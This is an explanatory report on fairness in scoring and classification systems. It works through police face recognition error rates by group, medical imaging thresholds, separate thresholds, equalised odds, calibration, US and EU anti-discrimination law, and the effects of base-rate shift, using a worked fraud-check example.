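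### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it with the same volunteers. Scores for the right person were never below 3,981, and scores for a wrong person were never above 3,051. Any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 therefore gave a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero in every group.

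This is perfect prediction, which the impossibility theorems allow as an exception. It solves the problem by improving the information, whereas no change of threshold could have solved it with the old software. At a threshold of 0.8, the old software found 98.6% of white women with an FPR of 0.1%, while at 0.85 it found 98% of Black women with an FPR of 1.2%. Searches for white women were better on both measures, even with the stricter threshold for Black women.

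The new algorithm still produces gaps outside the range in which it made no errors:

| Threshold | Error | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,010 | FPR | 9.1% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 2,212 | FPR | 3.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 7,727 | Missed matches | 9.8% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 4.0% |

The differences between ethnic groups in the first two rows could be due to chance. They are also much smaller than with the old software. The FPR for Black women is now about three times that for white women, down from 99 times. In the last row, the differences between Asian subjects and the others, and between Black women and Black men, are statistically significant.

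The range of thresholds that produces no errors may be narrower in practice. Blurred pictures would lower the scores of correct matches, and a database of 19 million photographs would probably contain some closer lookalikes than a database of 180,000. If the lookalikes' scores then overlapped with those of correct matches, police would again have to choose between false matches and misses. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", but the published *Summary* says only that it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". The laboratory's results support the *Summary*'s narrower claim, and the threshold still needs testing with real police pictures.

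The Home Office planned to test the algorithm in operation early in 2026 and introduce it later that year. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the search was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Also in November, the government announced plans in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) for a law on police use of face recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

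### Live face recognition

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Almost nobody who passes is on the list, so the FPR has to be extremely low for most alerts to be correct. Bot Mutiny reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces during a five-month trial, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at least 93% of alerts were correct.

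The nine errors can seem trivial or substantial depending on the denominator. They make up about one in 153,000 faces scanned, which is close to the FPR, but up to 7% of alerts, which is one minus the PPV. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the error rate.

A system can have a low FPR and still not be useful. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police scanned more than 500,000 faces on London's railways with only one false match. The trial cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests.

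A high PPV also doesn't show that error rates are equal across groups. Suppose 900,000 people from one group and 100,000 from another pass the cameras, and each group has 90 correct alerts and 5 incorrect ones. The PPV is 95% for both, but an innocent member of the smaller group is nine times as likely to trigger an alert. Chouldechova's identity implies this difference when the groups have equal PPV and TPR but people in the smaller group are nine times as likely to be on the watchlist.

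Police therefore have to measure the FPR for each group separately, which requires an estimate, not available from the list of alerts, of how many people from each group passed the cameras. Even with a good estimate, there may be too few errors for a reliable comparison. If a group made up 10% of passers-by and had three of nine false alerts, its FPR would be 4.5 times that of everyone else. But even if the groups' true FPRs were equal, three or more of the nine would fall in that group by chance about 5% of the time. A laboratory test can use a lower threshold to produce more errors, but the difference in FPR between groups may not be the same at the threshold police use.

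Even a rare error matters to the person stopped. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, is suing the Metropolitan Police after a false alert. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

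### Medical images at a shared threshold

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps between groups in 133 models that detect disease in X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. They wanted to know whether the gaps arose because the models were worse at separating sick from healthy patients in some groups, or because a shared threshold put the groups at different operating points.

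They used 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Each model combined one of 13 publicly available image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, with a simple classifier for one medical finding, such as pneumonia. The researchers set each model's threshold to detect 80% of the positive cases in a separate set of images, then applied that threshold to everyone. They defined the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. This gap is above zero even when all groups are alike, so they estimated its size by chance by repeatedly drawing new samples of patients, keeping each patient's images together.

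The clearest results came from 117 chest X-ray models, tested at two hospitals that recorded patients' race:

| Race gaps in 117 models | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in the area under the ROC curve | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in TPR | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in FPR | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in FPR | 12 points | 6 points |
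| Median gap in FPR expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

When the researchers combined all the hospitals, the median gap in FPR was 21 points, and 40 models had a significant gap in the area under the curve. Part of these gaps came from differences between hospitals, since all the Hispanic patients in the test were from one hospital and most of the Asian patients were from the other. An auditor who pools data from several sites could therefore mistake a difference between sites for a difference between races.

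The result did not depend on a particular encoder. The researchers found the same gap at the threshold in 299 other models, including some whose encoders they had trained on equal numbers of images from each racial group.

The study is less conclusive about whether the models separate sick from healthy patients equally well across groups. In the typical model at the first hospital, a gap in the area under the curve had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant, and the median gap was 0.06. A real gap of 0.06 would matter, and the test could easily have missed it. The study also didn't establish why the FPRs differed. If a disease is more common in one group, even well-calibrated scores can produce different FPRs, as the slope formula implies.

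Moving the shared threshold would change the FPR in every group, but the groups would still have different combinations of true and false positive rates as long as their scores were distributed differently. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model, although they did not test whether adjusting it removes the gaps. Separate thresholds would not be enough for age, because within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had a significant gap between age groups in the area under the curve. Those models were worse at telling sick from healthy patients at some ages than at others, whatever the threshold.

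## Setting different thresholds for different groups

If a single threshold doesn't produce acceptable rates, an organisation can set a different one for each group. With the old police face search, a threshold of 0.85 for Black women and 0.8 for white women would have cut the FPR gap between them from 9.8 percentage points to 1.1, with few extra misses.

Separate thresholds are a form of post-processing, which changes how an organisation turns scores into decisions without retraining the model. The organisation needs each person's score and group, and past outcomes that show the effect of each threshold. It can choose any point on or below a group's ROC curve, but it cannot raise the curve.

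### Equal true positive rates

To equalise TPR, the office chooses a height on the ROC plot and finds the threshold at which each group's curve reaches it. With a fine-grained score, one threshold per group is enough. The fraud check has only five possible scores, but thresholds of 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B nearly equalise TPR, at 84% and 85%. But the office would investigate another 210 honest claimants in group B to catch another 90 fraudsters, and errors among the 2,000 claimants would rise from 480 to 600.

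The office could instead raise group A's threshold to 0.7 and leave group B's at 0.5. The gap in TPR would fall from 29 points to 9, and the gap in FPR from 23.9 points to 3.9. Total errors would stay at 480, because clearing the 200 people in group A with a score of 0.5 would spare 100 honest claimants but miss 100 fraudsters.

Hardt and colleagues show that the total harm from errors is a convex function of the shared TPR, so a simple search finds the TPR that minimizes it. In the fraud check, that TPR is 55% if both errors are equally harmful. If a wrongful investigation counts as 2 and a missed fraud as 3, as before, every shared TPR from 64% to 84% gives the same minimum total of 1,320. A single threshold of 0.5 gives a lower total of 1,175.

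### Equalised odds and the overlap of the curves

Equalised odds is harder because both groups must operate at the same point, and their curves may meet only at the corners of the plot. Hardt and colleagues solve this with lotteries, which let a group operate anywhere between its curve and the diagonal. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw each group's ROC curve and bridge any dents in it with straight lines.
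2. At every FPR, take the lowest of the curves. Every group can reach the points on or below this boundary, down to the diagonal.
3. Choose the point on the boundary with the lowest total cost.
4. Find a rule that puts each group there. If a single threshold won't do, set two. The system flags everyone above the upper one, nobody below the lower one and a fixed random share of the people in between.

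In the fraud check, group B's TPR and FPR at a threshold of 0.5 are already a point on group A's ROC curve, so group B keeps its threshold. In group A, the office flags everyone who scores 0.9 and a random 68% of those who score 0.7. It catches 275 of the group's 500 fraudsters and investigates about 61 of its 500 honest claimants, so both groups have a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 12.1%. Total errors across the two groups rise from 480 to about 506.

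The 68% is imprecise because group B's TPR has a margin of error of 5.6 points. Matching the TPR at either end of that range would mean flagging 48% or 88% of the people in group A with a score of 0.7.

Matching both rates is also unusually easy at this point on the curves. If the office wanted a shared TPR of 85%, group B would need an FPR of 42.1%. Group A's curve reaches a TPR of 86.6% at that FPR, so the office would have to make worse decisions about group A than its scores allow. Tang and Zhang (2022) note in *Attainability and Optimality* that, in general, the adjusted rule does no better than the original did for its worst-served group, and often does worse. They also prove that a rule without randomness can satisfy equalised odds only under restrictive conditions, whereas a randomised one almost always can.

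An office that has kept the flags but not the scores has fewer options. Its best rule for achieving equalised odds would be to ignore a random quarter of the flags in group A and investigate a random sixth of the unflagged claimants in group B. Both groups would then have a TPR of 62.5% and an FPR of 26.8%, and the rule would make about 621 errors.

Exact equality may not be worth the loss of utility. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) shows that, if the office always uses the best available rule, each equal step towards equalised odds loses at least as much utility as the previous one. Halving the violation therefore loses at most half as much utility as removing it. Xu measures both the violation and the loss in units of information, but the fraud check follows a similar pattern. Closing the first 20 points of the TPR gap causes no extra errors, while closing the last 9 causes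 26.

### Equal PPV and FOR

Benger and Ligett solve the corresponding problem for PPV and FOR. They first find the pairs of values that a single group can reach. For any given share flagged, they flag people from the highest score down, using a lottery at the last score if not everyone who has it can be flagged. This gives the highest possible PPV and the lowest possible FOR for that share. Mixing this rule with a lottery that ignores the scores moves both values towards the base rate. Repeating this for every share gives the group's feasible region, and the groups can have equal PPV and equal FOR at any pair that lies in all their regions.

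Ordinary thresholds produce only a few of these pairs:

| Threshold | PPV and FOR in A | PPV and FOR in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% and 40% | 90% and 26.8% |
| 0.7 | 80% and 30% | 76.7% and 21.8% |
| 0.5 | 70% and 20% | 66% and 18% |
| 0.3 | 60% and 10% | 46.4% and 10% |

No pair of PPV and FOR values in group A's column appears in group B's, so no combination of thresholds makes both measures equal across the groups. Randomly flagging half of the people in group B who score 0.5 does make them equal, by moving group B to the point found earlier on its ROC curve. PPV is then 70% and FOR is 20% in both groups. The number of errors stays at 480, but the gap in TPR grows from 29 to 37 percentage points.

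Unusually, both groups are at the edge of their feasible regions here. At a PPV of 60%, group A could have a FOR of 10%, but group B could not get below 17%. To give both groups the same FOR at that PPV, the office would have to make less accurate decisions about group A, flagging some of its members while clearing others with higher scores.

Benger and Ligett applied their method to American credit scores. The most accurate unconstrained rule classified 88.2% of people correctly. Among the applicants it approved, 91% of white and 79% of black applicants would repay. Among those it refused, 20% of white and 13% of black applicants would have repaid. The best rule that equalized these figures across the two groups classified 86.8% of people correctly. In each group, 91% of the applicants it approved would repay, and 23% of those it refused would have repaid.

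The loss of accuracy is small, but the change is bad for black applicants. Both of their figures rise while their overall repayment rate stays the same, which is possible only if the lender approves fewer of them. The lender would also have to approve some white applicants while refusing others with better scores.

Benger and Ligett assigned each COMPAS score the average reoffending rate of everyone who received it and treated the result as calibrated. The most accurate rule with equal PPV and FOR flagged black defendants with a score of 5 or more. No threshold produced the matching rule for white defendants, but the nearest was 6. White defendants would therefore generally need a higher score to be flagged, which would widen the gap in FPR that ProPublica criticised.

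On Californian income data, where the researchers had to estimate calibrated scores, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%. The average gaps between men and women were below half a percentage point for both PPV and FOR. The method can also find the rule whose error rates differ least among all the rules with equal PPV and FOR, and that rule was often almost as accurate as the best. With many groups, however, the regions may share no pair of PPV and FOR values.

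The fraud check's options, with figures for A and B in that order, are:

| Rule | TPR | FPR | PPV | FOR | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at 0.5 | 84%, 55% | 36%, 12.1% | 70%, 66% | 20%, 18% | 480 |
| A at 0.5, B at 0.3 | 84%, 85% | 36%, 42.1% | 70%, 46% | 20%, 10% | 600 |
| A at 0.7, B at 0.5 | 64%, 55% | 16%, 12.1% | 80%, 66% | 30%, 18% | 480 |
| Equalised odds | 55%, 55% | 12.1%, 12.1% | 82%, 66% | 34%, 18% | 506 |
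| Equal PPV and FOR | 84%, 47% | 36%, 8.6% | 70%, 70% | 20%, 20% | 480 |

Three of the five rules make the same number of errors but differ in who suffers them, so counting errors is not enough to choose among those three.

### Keeping the scores calibrated

An organisation that gives officials scores instead of flags may want to keep the scores calibrated while removing one disparity between groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows when this is possible. It measures false positives by the average score of negative cases and false negatives by the average score of positive cases, as the balance conditions do. Calibrated scores can meet only one balance condition, and the same limit applies to weighted sums of the two measures, so the groups can match on one such sum but not on two.

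Their method leaves the worse-served group's scores unchanged and makes the other group's scores less informative by replacing a random share of them with that group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because the people whose scores are replaced are a random sample of their group. In group B, for example, these people would all get a score of 30%, and about 30% of them would be fraudsters.

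In the fraud check, the method can't equalise the groups' average scores for either honest claimants or fraudsters. Honest claimants average 0.34 in group A and 0.22 in group B, and giving everyone in group B that group's base rate as their score would raise the 0.22 only to 0.3. Fraudsters in group B average 0.49, but giving everyone in group A that group's base rate would lower the average for its fraudsters only to 0.5.

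If better information lowered the average score for honest claimants in group A to 0.26, the office could match that average for honest claimants in group B by giving a random half of group B a score of 0.3. Honest claimants in group B would then look riskier on average than before, and fraudsters in the group would be harder to catch because their average score would fall from 0.49 to 0.39.

Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle in COMPAS, where no amount of withheld information could equalise the false positive measure. On income data, they could equalise the false negative measure between women and men, but the gap in the false positive measure grew. The method did little harm only in predicting heart disease, where middle-aged and older adults already had similar weighted error rates. They prove that no other method that keeps the scores calibrated can achieve equality with fewer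 errors, and suggest that practitioners may do better to choose either equality or calibration.

### What equal rates have cost

Hardt and colleagues used their data on American credit scores to calculate how much profit a lender would give up under different rules. The lender in their model makes money on anyone whose chance of default is below 18%.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each race, set for profit | 100% |
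| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal chance of approval for people who would repay | 92.8% |
| The same, and an equal chance for people who would default | 80.2% |
| Equal share approved | 69.8% |

The third rule is what the paper calls equal opportunity, which means equal FPR if default is the positive outcome. The fourth is equalised odds, which costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it must judge every group as poorly as the one whose repayment it predicts worst, and can no longer use its better information about white borrowers. The lender would also become more cautious, so people in every group who would repay would find it slightly harder to get a loan.

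These figures depend on the researchers' choice to count a default on any account, which they made partly because the high default rate makes the differences between the rules easier to see. The 18% default rate at the cut-off corresponds to only about 2% on a new loan, so a real lender's losses could be quite different.

In 2017, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used Broward County records to simulate bail decisions by a court that detains 30% of defendants. They estimated that equalising FPR would increase violent crime by released defendants by about 7%, and that about 14% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the court would otherwise release. As *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes, they also proved that a threshold rule minimises expected loss when no rates have to match across groups.

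The loss of accuracy is often smaller than this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the fraud check. Lowering one group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 brings both of its error rates to within two percentage points of the other group's. Overall accuracy falls only from 75.1% to 72.9%, but PPV for the group with the lowered threshold falls from 68.5% to 53.9%. According to the same work, the loss of accuracy is small when group membership adds little to the other information in the model, and large when it adds a lot.

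*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool, in eight evaluations covering areas that included criminal justice, lending, health and education. Most of the results concern selection-rate parity. The tool reduced a model's gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points.

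The five failures with large gaps had two causes. Four disappeared when Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The COMPAS test set, for example, contained only one Native American defendant, whose result could determine the whole gap. The fifth came from choosing thresholds on the same records used to train the model. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3. An organisation should therefore choose its thresholds on records that were not used to train the model, and check the result on a further sample.

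The tool cut the racial gap by more than 95% in each of three models that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. Two of the models lost 15.9 and 14.8 points of accuracy, while the third lost only 1. The tool also gave equal weight to accuracy among positive and negative cases, which the original models had not done, so part of the loss was unrelated to fairness.

The ratio of flag rates between groups can also improve because a model flags too many people in every group. One of Narla's lending models flagged people in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the adjustment, the ratio was close to one, but the share flagged had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, while only 20% of borrowers had defaulted.

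Building the fairness requirement into training can preserve more accuracy. Tang and Zhang prove that, if randomised decisions are allowed, this approach does at least as well as adjusting a finished yes-or-no classifier. But Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) point out in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* that the model must then be retrained whenever the target changes. Their method trains the model so that later adjustments for selection-rate parity reduce accuracy less.

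Another option is to allow small gaps between groups. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) presents a method that can hold the gaps in share flagged, TPR, FPR and PPV to 5 percentage points each on the records used to set it. If the method cannot meet all four limits, it relaxes them as little as possible.

### Group membership, lotteries and worse results for one group

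Separate thresholds treat people differently because of their group. Under equalised odds, the office investigates a claimant in group B with a score of 0.5 but may clear one in group A with a score of 0.7. If scores mean the same risk in both groups, the office is holding the two groups to different standards of evidence. In the old police search, scores did not mean the same risk in both groups, and a higher threshold for Black women would have brought the standards closer together. An organisation should therefore check calibration before it judges what effect separate thresholds would have.

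But calibration does not show why the groups differ. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics. In the first, the most accurate score combines a sound predictor, such as a driving record, with a feature that only indicates race. Adjusting the score for equalised odds removes the racial information. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between racial groups, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. The same adjustment adds race to a score that did not use it. No test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to examine how the predictors work.

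Another objection concerns the use of lotteries. Under equalised odds, about 64 of the 200 people in group A with a score of 0.7 avoid investigation by luck. A lottery between people with the same score is easy to defend if the office can't distinguish them, and a finer score would make it unnecessary. A lottery is harder to defend where the shared point is below a group's curve, because the office must then flag some people while clearing others with higher scores, even if it measures the same scores better.

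Randomness also creates practical problems. Narla found that the Fairlearn tool gave different results on otherwise identical runs until its random seed was fixed. Without a fixed and recorded draw, an official could rerun a case until they got the answer they wanted, and a claimant could not check the decision on appeal. Tang and Zhang warn that misuse could turn a randomised rule into a deterministic one that no longer equalises the error rates. They recommend that high-stakes decisions also use fairness standards that consider individuals.

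Whether equalizing error rates makes people worse off depends on what happens to those who are flagged. In the fraud check, moving group A to group B's error rates means that 119 fewer honest claimants are flagged but 145 more frauds go undetected. In the rent scheme, the same change only takes help away from group A.

Hardt and colleagues defend the loss because it changes incentives. A lender that must equalise error rates loses money when it predicts badly for one group, so it has a reason to collect better data about that group. Under an ordinary threshold, the poor predictions harm the group instead, and it can do little about them. This argument works well for a lender, which loses money on its own mistakes, but it is weaker for a court or a benefits office, whose mistakes mostly harm crime victims, taxpayers or people who lose help.

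### The law in the United States

American law is strictest about employment tests. In the 1980s, the government's employment service ranked applicants within their own racial group on an aptitude test, which has much the same effect as separate cut-offs. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter published by the National Academies, examines how the Departments of Labor and Justice reached opposite conclusions about whether this was legal and fair. A National Academies committee supported score adjustments in 1989, partly because the test's errors fell more heavily on minority applicants, which is close to the modern argument for equal error rates.

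The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers to adjust the scores of, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results ..." employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban makes no exception for equalising error rates. A hiring algorithm's score may well count as such a test, so setting separate thresholds by race or sex would be very risky legally. Under the U.S. Code (1995), employers may still act on the results of a professionally developed ability test if they do not use it to discriminate.

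The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics, so the race-specific thresholds in Hardt and colleagues' case study would be unlawful for ordinary loans. The main exception is for special purpose credit programmes, which can offer disadvantaged groups credit on different terms. Regulators have withdrawn their encouragement of these programmes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rescinded its guidance in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). Seven federal agencies dropped other guidance in August, according to Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026).

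Public bodies face constitutional limits as well. Courts apply their strictest standard of review to government decisions that classify people by race, and a somewhat less strict one to those that classify by sex. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the use of sex in COMPAS because it improved accuracy.

A single threshold can also be unlawful under the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers neutral rules that harm one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. In April 2025, the president told federal agencies by executive order to give such cases the lowest priority. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

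The CFPB has also removed or narrowed three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its November 2025 proposal included ending disparate-impact liability under that regulation. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October 2026. A civil rights group's challenge that month was the second against the rollback, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

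These changes do not repeal the statutes, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under federal employment law and the Fair Housing Act. Many states also have their own rules. An American organisation that finds a large gap between groups usually takes less legal risk by changing the model, the inputs or the threshold for everyone than by setting a different threshold for each race.

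### The law in the European Union

European data protection law restricts some of the information needed to set separate thresholds. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover sex and age, so organisations can use them more easily, although equality law still limits how they use them.

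The EU's AI Act adds an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must also protect the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

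This exception fits an audit better than a permanent system of ethnic thresholds. An auditor can measure each group's rates on a sample and then delete the data. Separate thresholds require knowing every new applicant's ethnicity when the decision is made, which the exception does not clearly allow. The act's main obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed extending the exception to AI systems that are not high-risk.

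Permission to hold the data would not make separate thresholds lawful. Under EU equality law, treating someone less favourably because of race is generally direct discrimination, which an organisation cannot justify by showing that its statistics are accurate. The Court of Justice was similarly strict about sex in 2011, when it struck down an exemption that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums. EU equality law does allow member states to adopt positive action to compensate for disadvantage.

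## Checking the operating point when base rates change

An organisation chooses its thresholds using past records and then applies them to people whose circumstances may have changed. A jobs programme might reduce fraud in one group, or a factory closure might increase loan defaults in another. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancer in the gullet, lists biased sampling and the season among common causes of such changes in medicine. When base rates change, some of the classifier's rates change too, even though nobody has altered the system, and groups whose rates used to match may no longer match.

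### What moves and what stays the same

Suppose group B's base rate falls from 30% to 15%, but the scores of its fraudsters are spread out as before, and so are those of its honest claimants. Researchers call this label shift, or prior probability shift. TPR depends only on the scores of fraudsters and FPR only on those of honest claimants, so they stay at 55% and 12.1%. The other figures also depend on how many fraudsters there are:

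| Group B, threshold 0.5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 15% |
| TPR | 55% | 55% |
| FPR | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| PPV | 66% | 44% |
| FOR | 18% | 8.3% |
| Share flagged | 25% | 18.6% |
| Fraudsters among people scoring 0.9 | 90% | 79% |
| Fraudsters among people scoring 0.5 | 50% | 29% |

A flag still multiplies the odds of fraud by 4.53, but the odds start lower, so most of the people investigated in group B are now honest. The scores are no longer calibrated, because they all overstate the risk.

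The effect on fairness depends on which fairness measure the office chose. If it had adopted the equalised odds rule from the previous section, the error rates would still match between the groups, but the gap in PPV would grow from 16 to 38 percentage points. If it had adopted the rule with equal PPV and FOR, group B's PPV would fall to 49% while group A's stayed at 70%.

TPR and FPR stay the same only if the threshold does. An office that always investigated 250 members of group B would have to lower its threshold as fraud became rarer, and group B's FPR would rise from 12.1% to 18.6%.

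Correcting ProPublica's COMPAS data had much the same effect as a fall in base rates. As *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* explains, ProPublica should have dropped everyone whose COMPAS assessment was after 1 April 2014, because two years had not yet passed. It dropped only those who had not reoffended and kept 998 who had. Removing the 998 hardly changes the error rates, because their scores resembled those of other reoffenders, but it lowers PPV from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants.

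### Shifts that differ between groups

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study base rates that change by different amounts in different groups. They assume that, within each group, the distributions of recorded features among positive cases and among negative cases stay the same. They prove that a rule that satisfies equalised odds or equal opportunity before such a shift still satisfies it afterwards.

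Selection-rate parity usually fails when base rates change. For each one-point change in a group's base rate, the share of that group flagged changes by TPR − FPR, which is 0.43 points in group B. If the office flagged 25% of each group and group B's base rate then fell by 15 points, group A's base rate would have to fall by 17.9 points for the flagged shares to match again.

A change in base rates can also make equal PPVs unequal. By Bayes' rule, they stay equal only if the prior odds change by the same factor in every group. Group B's odds fall to 41% of their old value, so group A's base rate would have to fall from 50% to 29% to keep the PPVs equal.

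For organisations that need selection-rate parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction that uses no new outcomes:

1. Estimate each group's new base rate from its recent scores. The simplest way, described by Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, is p = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), with TPR and FPR taken from the old records. In group B, this gives (18.6 − 12.1) / 42.9, or 15%.
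2. Multiply the odds of every score by the new prior odds divided by the old. In group B the factor is 0.41, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.49.
3. Choose a threshold for each group that makes the shares flagged equal.

In a test on artificial data, two groups' base rates changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. Correcting the scores and choosing new thresholds reduced the gap in selection rates from 10.6 points to 2, but accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81% and the sum of the gaps in TPR and FPR grew from 3 points to 15. Choosing new thresholds without correcting the scores did almost as well, with a selection-rate gap of 2.3 points. This makes sense because the correction doesn't change anyone's rank within their group. It mainly helps the organisation decide how many people to flag.

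On census data, with the groups' base rates set to 15% and 40%, the method cut the gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In both tests, the researchers created a shift that satisfied their assumption. The results therefore show that the method works when the assumption holds, but they do not show how often it holds.

An error in the data can look like a change in base rates. Biswas and Mukherjee treat COMPAS as a real example of changing base rates, because the share of white defendants who reoffended rises from 32.7% in the 2013 records to 63.6% in the 2014 records, and the share of black defendants rises from 48.6% to 70.6%. But ProPublica mistakenly kept only the reoffenders among defendants assessed after 1 April 2014, which can explain the jump. If courts had assessed the same number of white defendants every month of 2014 and 32.7% of them had reoffended,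 this error would have produced a rate of about 66%.

### Telling a change in base rates from a change in scores

Group B's base rate could also fall to 15% through covariate shift. Suppose each score still meant the same risk, but far more people had low scores, with 840 members of the group at 0.1, 110 at 0.3, 20 each at 0.5 and 0.7, and 10 at 0.9. The scores would still be calibrated and PPV would still be 66%, but TPR would fall to 22% and FPR to 2%, which reverses the pattern in the table.

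An office can't always tell from the scores alone whether label shift has occurred or each score has kept its meaning. After the label shift, group B has about 514 people with a score of 0.1, 300 with 0.3, 86 with 0.5, 71 with 0.7 and 29 with 0.9. These counts imply a base rate of 15% if label shift produced them, but 26% if each score kept its meaning.

The scores can sometimes rule out label shift. If the 840 people scored 0.1, the office would flag only 5% of group B, and the formula would give a base rate of −17%, which is impossible. The label shift assumption is also wrong if estimates from different thresholds disagree by more than sampling error.

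The office can answer the question faster by using outcomes, some of which it already collects. Among the 86 members of group B with a score of 0.5, its investigators would find about 25 fraudsters after a label shift, and 43 if that score still meant a 50% probability of fraud.

Knowing how the inputs arise also helps identify the kind of shift. Label shift is possible when the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, and covariate shift is possible when the features lead to the outcome, as a low income may lead to default. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make this distinction for groups in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, but it also applies to periods. A fraud model probably uses both kinds of feature, such as inconsistent documents, which result from fraud, and unstable work, which may lead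 to it, so possibly neither pattern holds exactly.

A change in the base rate can also change what a typical positive case looks like. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, consider diseases that doctors define by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar. When average blood sugar falls, fewer people have diabetes, and those who do tend to be closer to the cut-off, where a test is more likely to miss them. Healthy people tend to be further from the cut-off, so TPR and FPR both fall. In the paper's simulations, both rates varied by up to 30 percentage points as the base rate changed.

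The paper also gives the example of a doctor testing for bacterial infection in patients, 10% of whom are infected. One study compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending the same hospital's orthopaedic clinic, and finds a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3%. These rates imply a PPV of 78%. In a study of the general population, the TPR is 72% and the FPR is 8%, which implies a PPV of 50%. Bayes' rule can still give the wrong PPV with the right base rate if the TPR and FPR come from the wrong population.

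### Recalibrating, moving the threshold or retraining

The right response depends on what the new outcomes show:

| New outcomes show | Response |
|---|---|
| TPR and FPR are steady, and the odds at every score have changed by the same factor | Correct the scores by that factor, then review the threshold |
| Each score means the same risk as before, but more or fewer people have it | Keep the scores and recheck the gaps between groups |
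| Higher scores still mean higher risk, but the risks are too extreme or too close together | Recalibrate the whole scale |
| The scores separate positive from negative cases less well than before | Retrain the model or find better information |

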